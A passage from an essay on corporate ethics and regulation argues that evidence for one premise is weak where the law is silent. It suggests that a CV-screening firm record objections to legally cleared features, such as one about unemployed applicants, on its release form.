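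The evidence for the fifth premise is therefore strongest where the law sets a minimum for something companies already did, and weak where the law doesn't cover a question. Researchers have hardly studied the questions the law leaves out, partly because companies seldom record them. The CV firm could easily record them by adding a line to its release form for objections to features the lawyers have cleared. The product manager would then have to answer the objection about unemployed applicants in writing, even if the answer was no.
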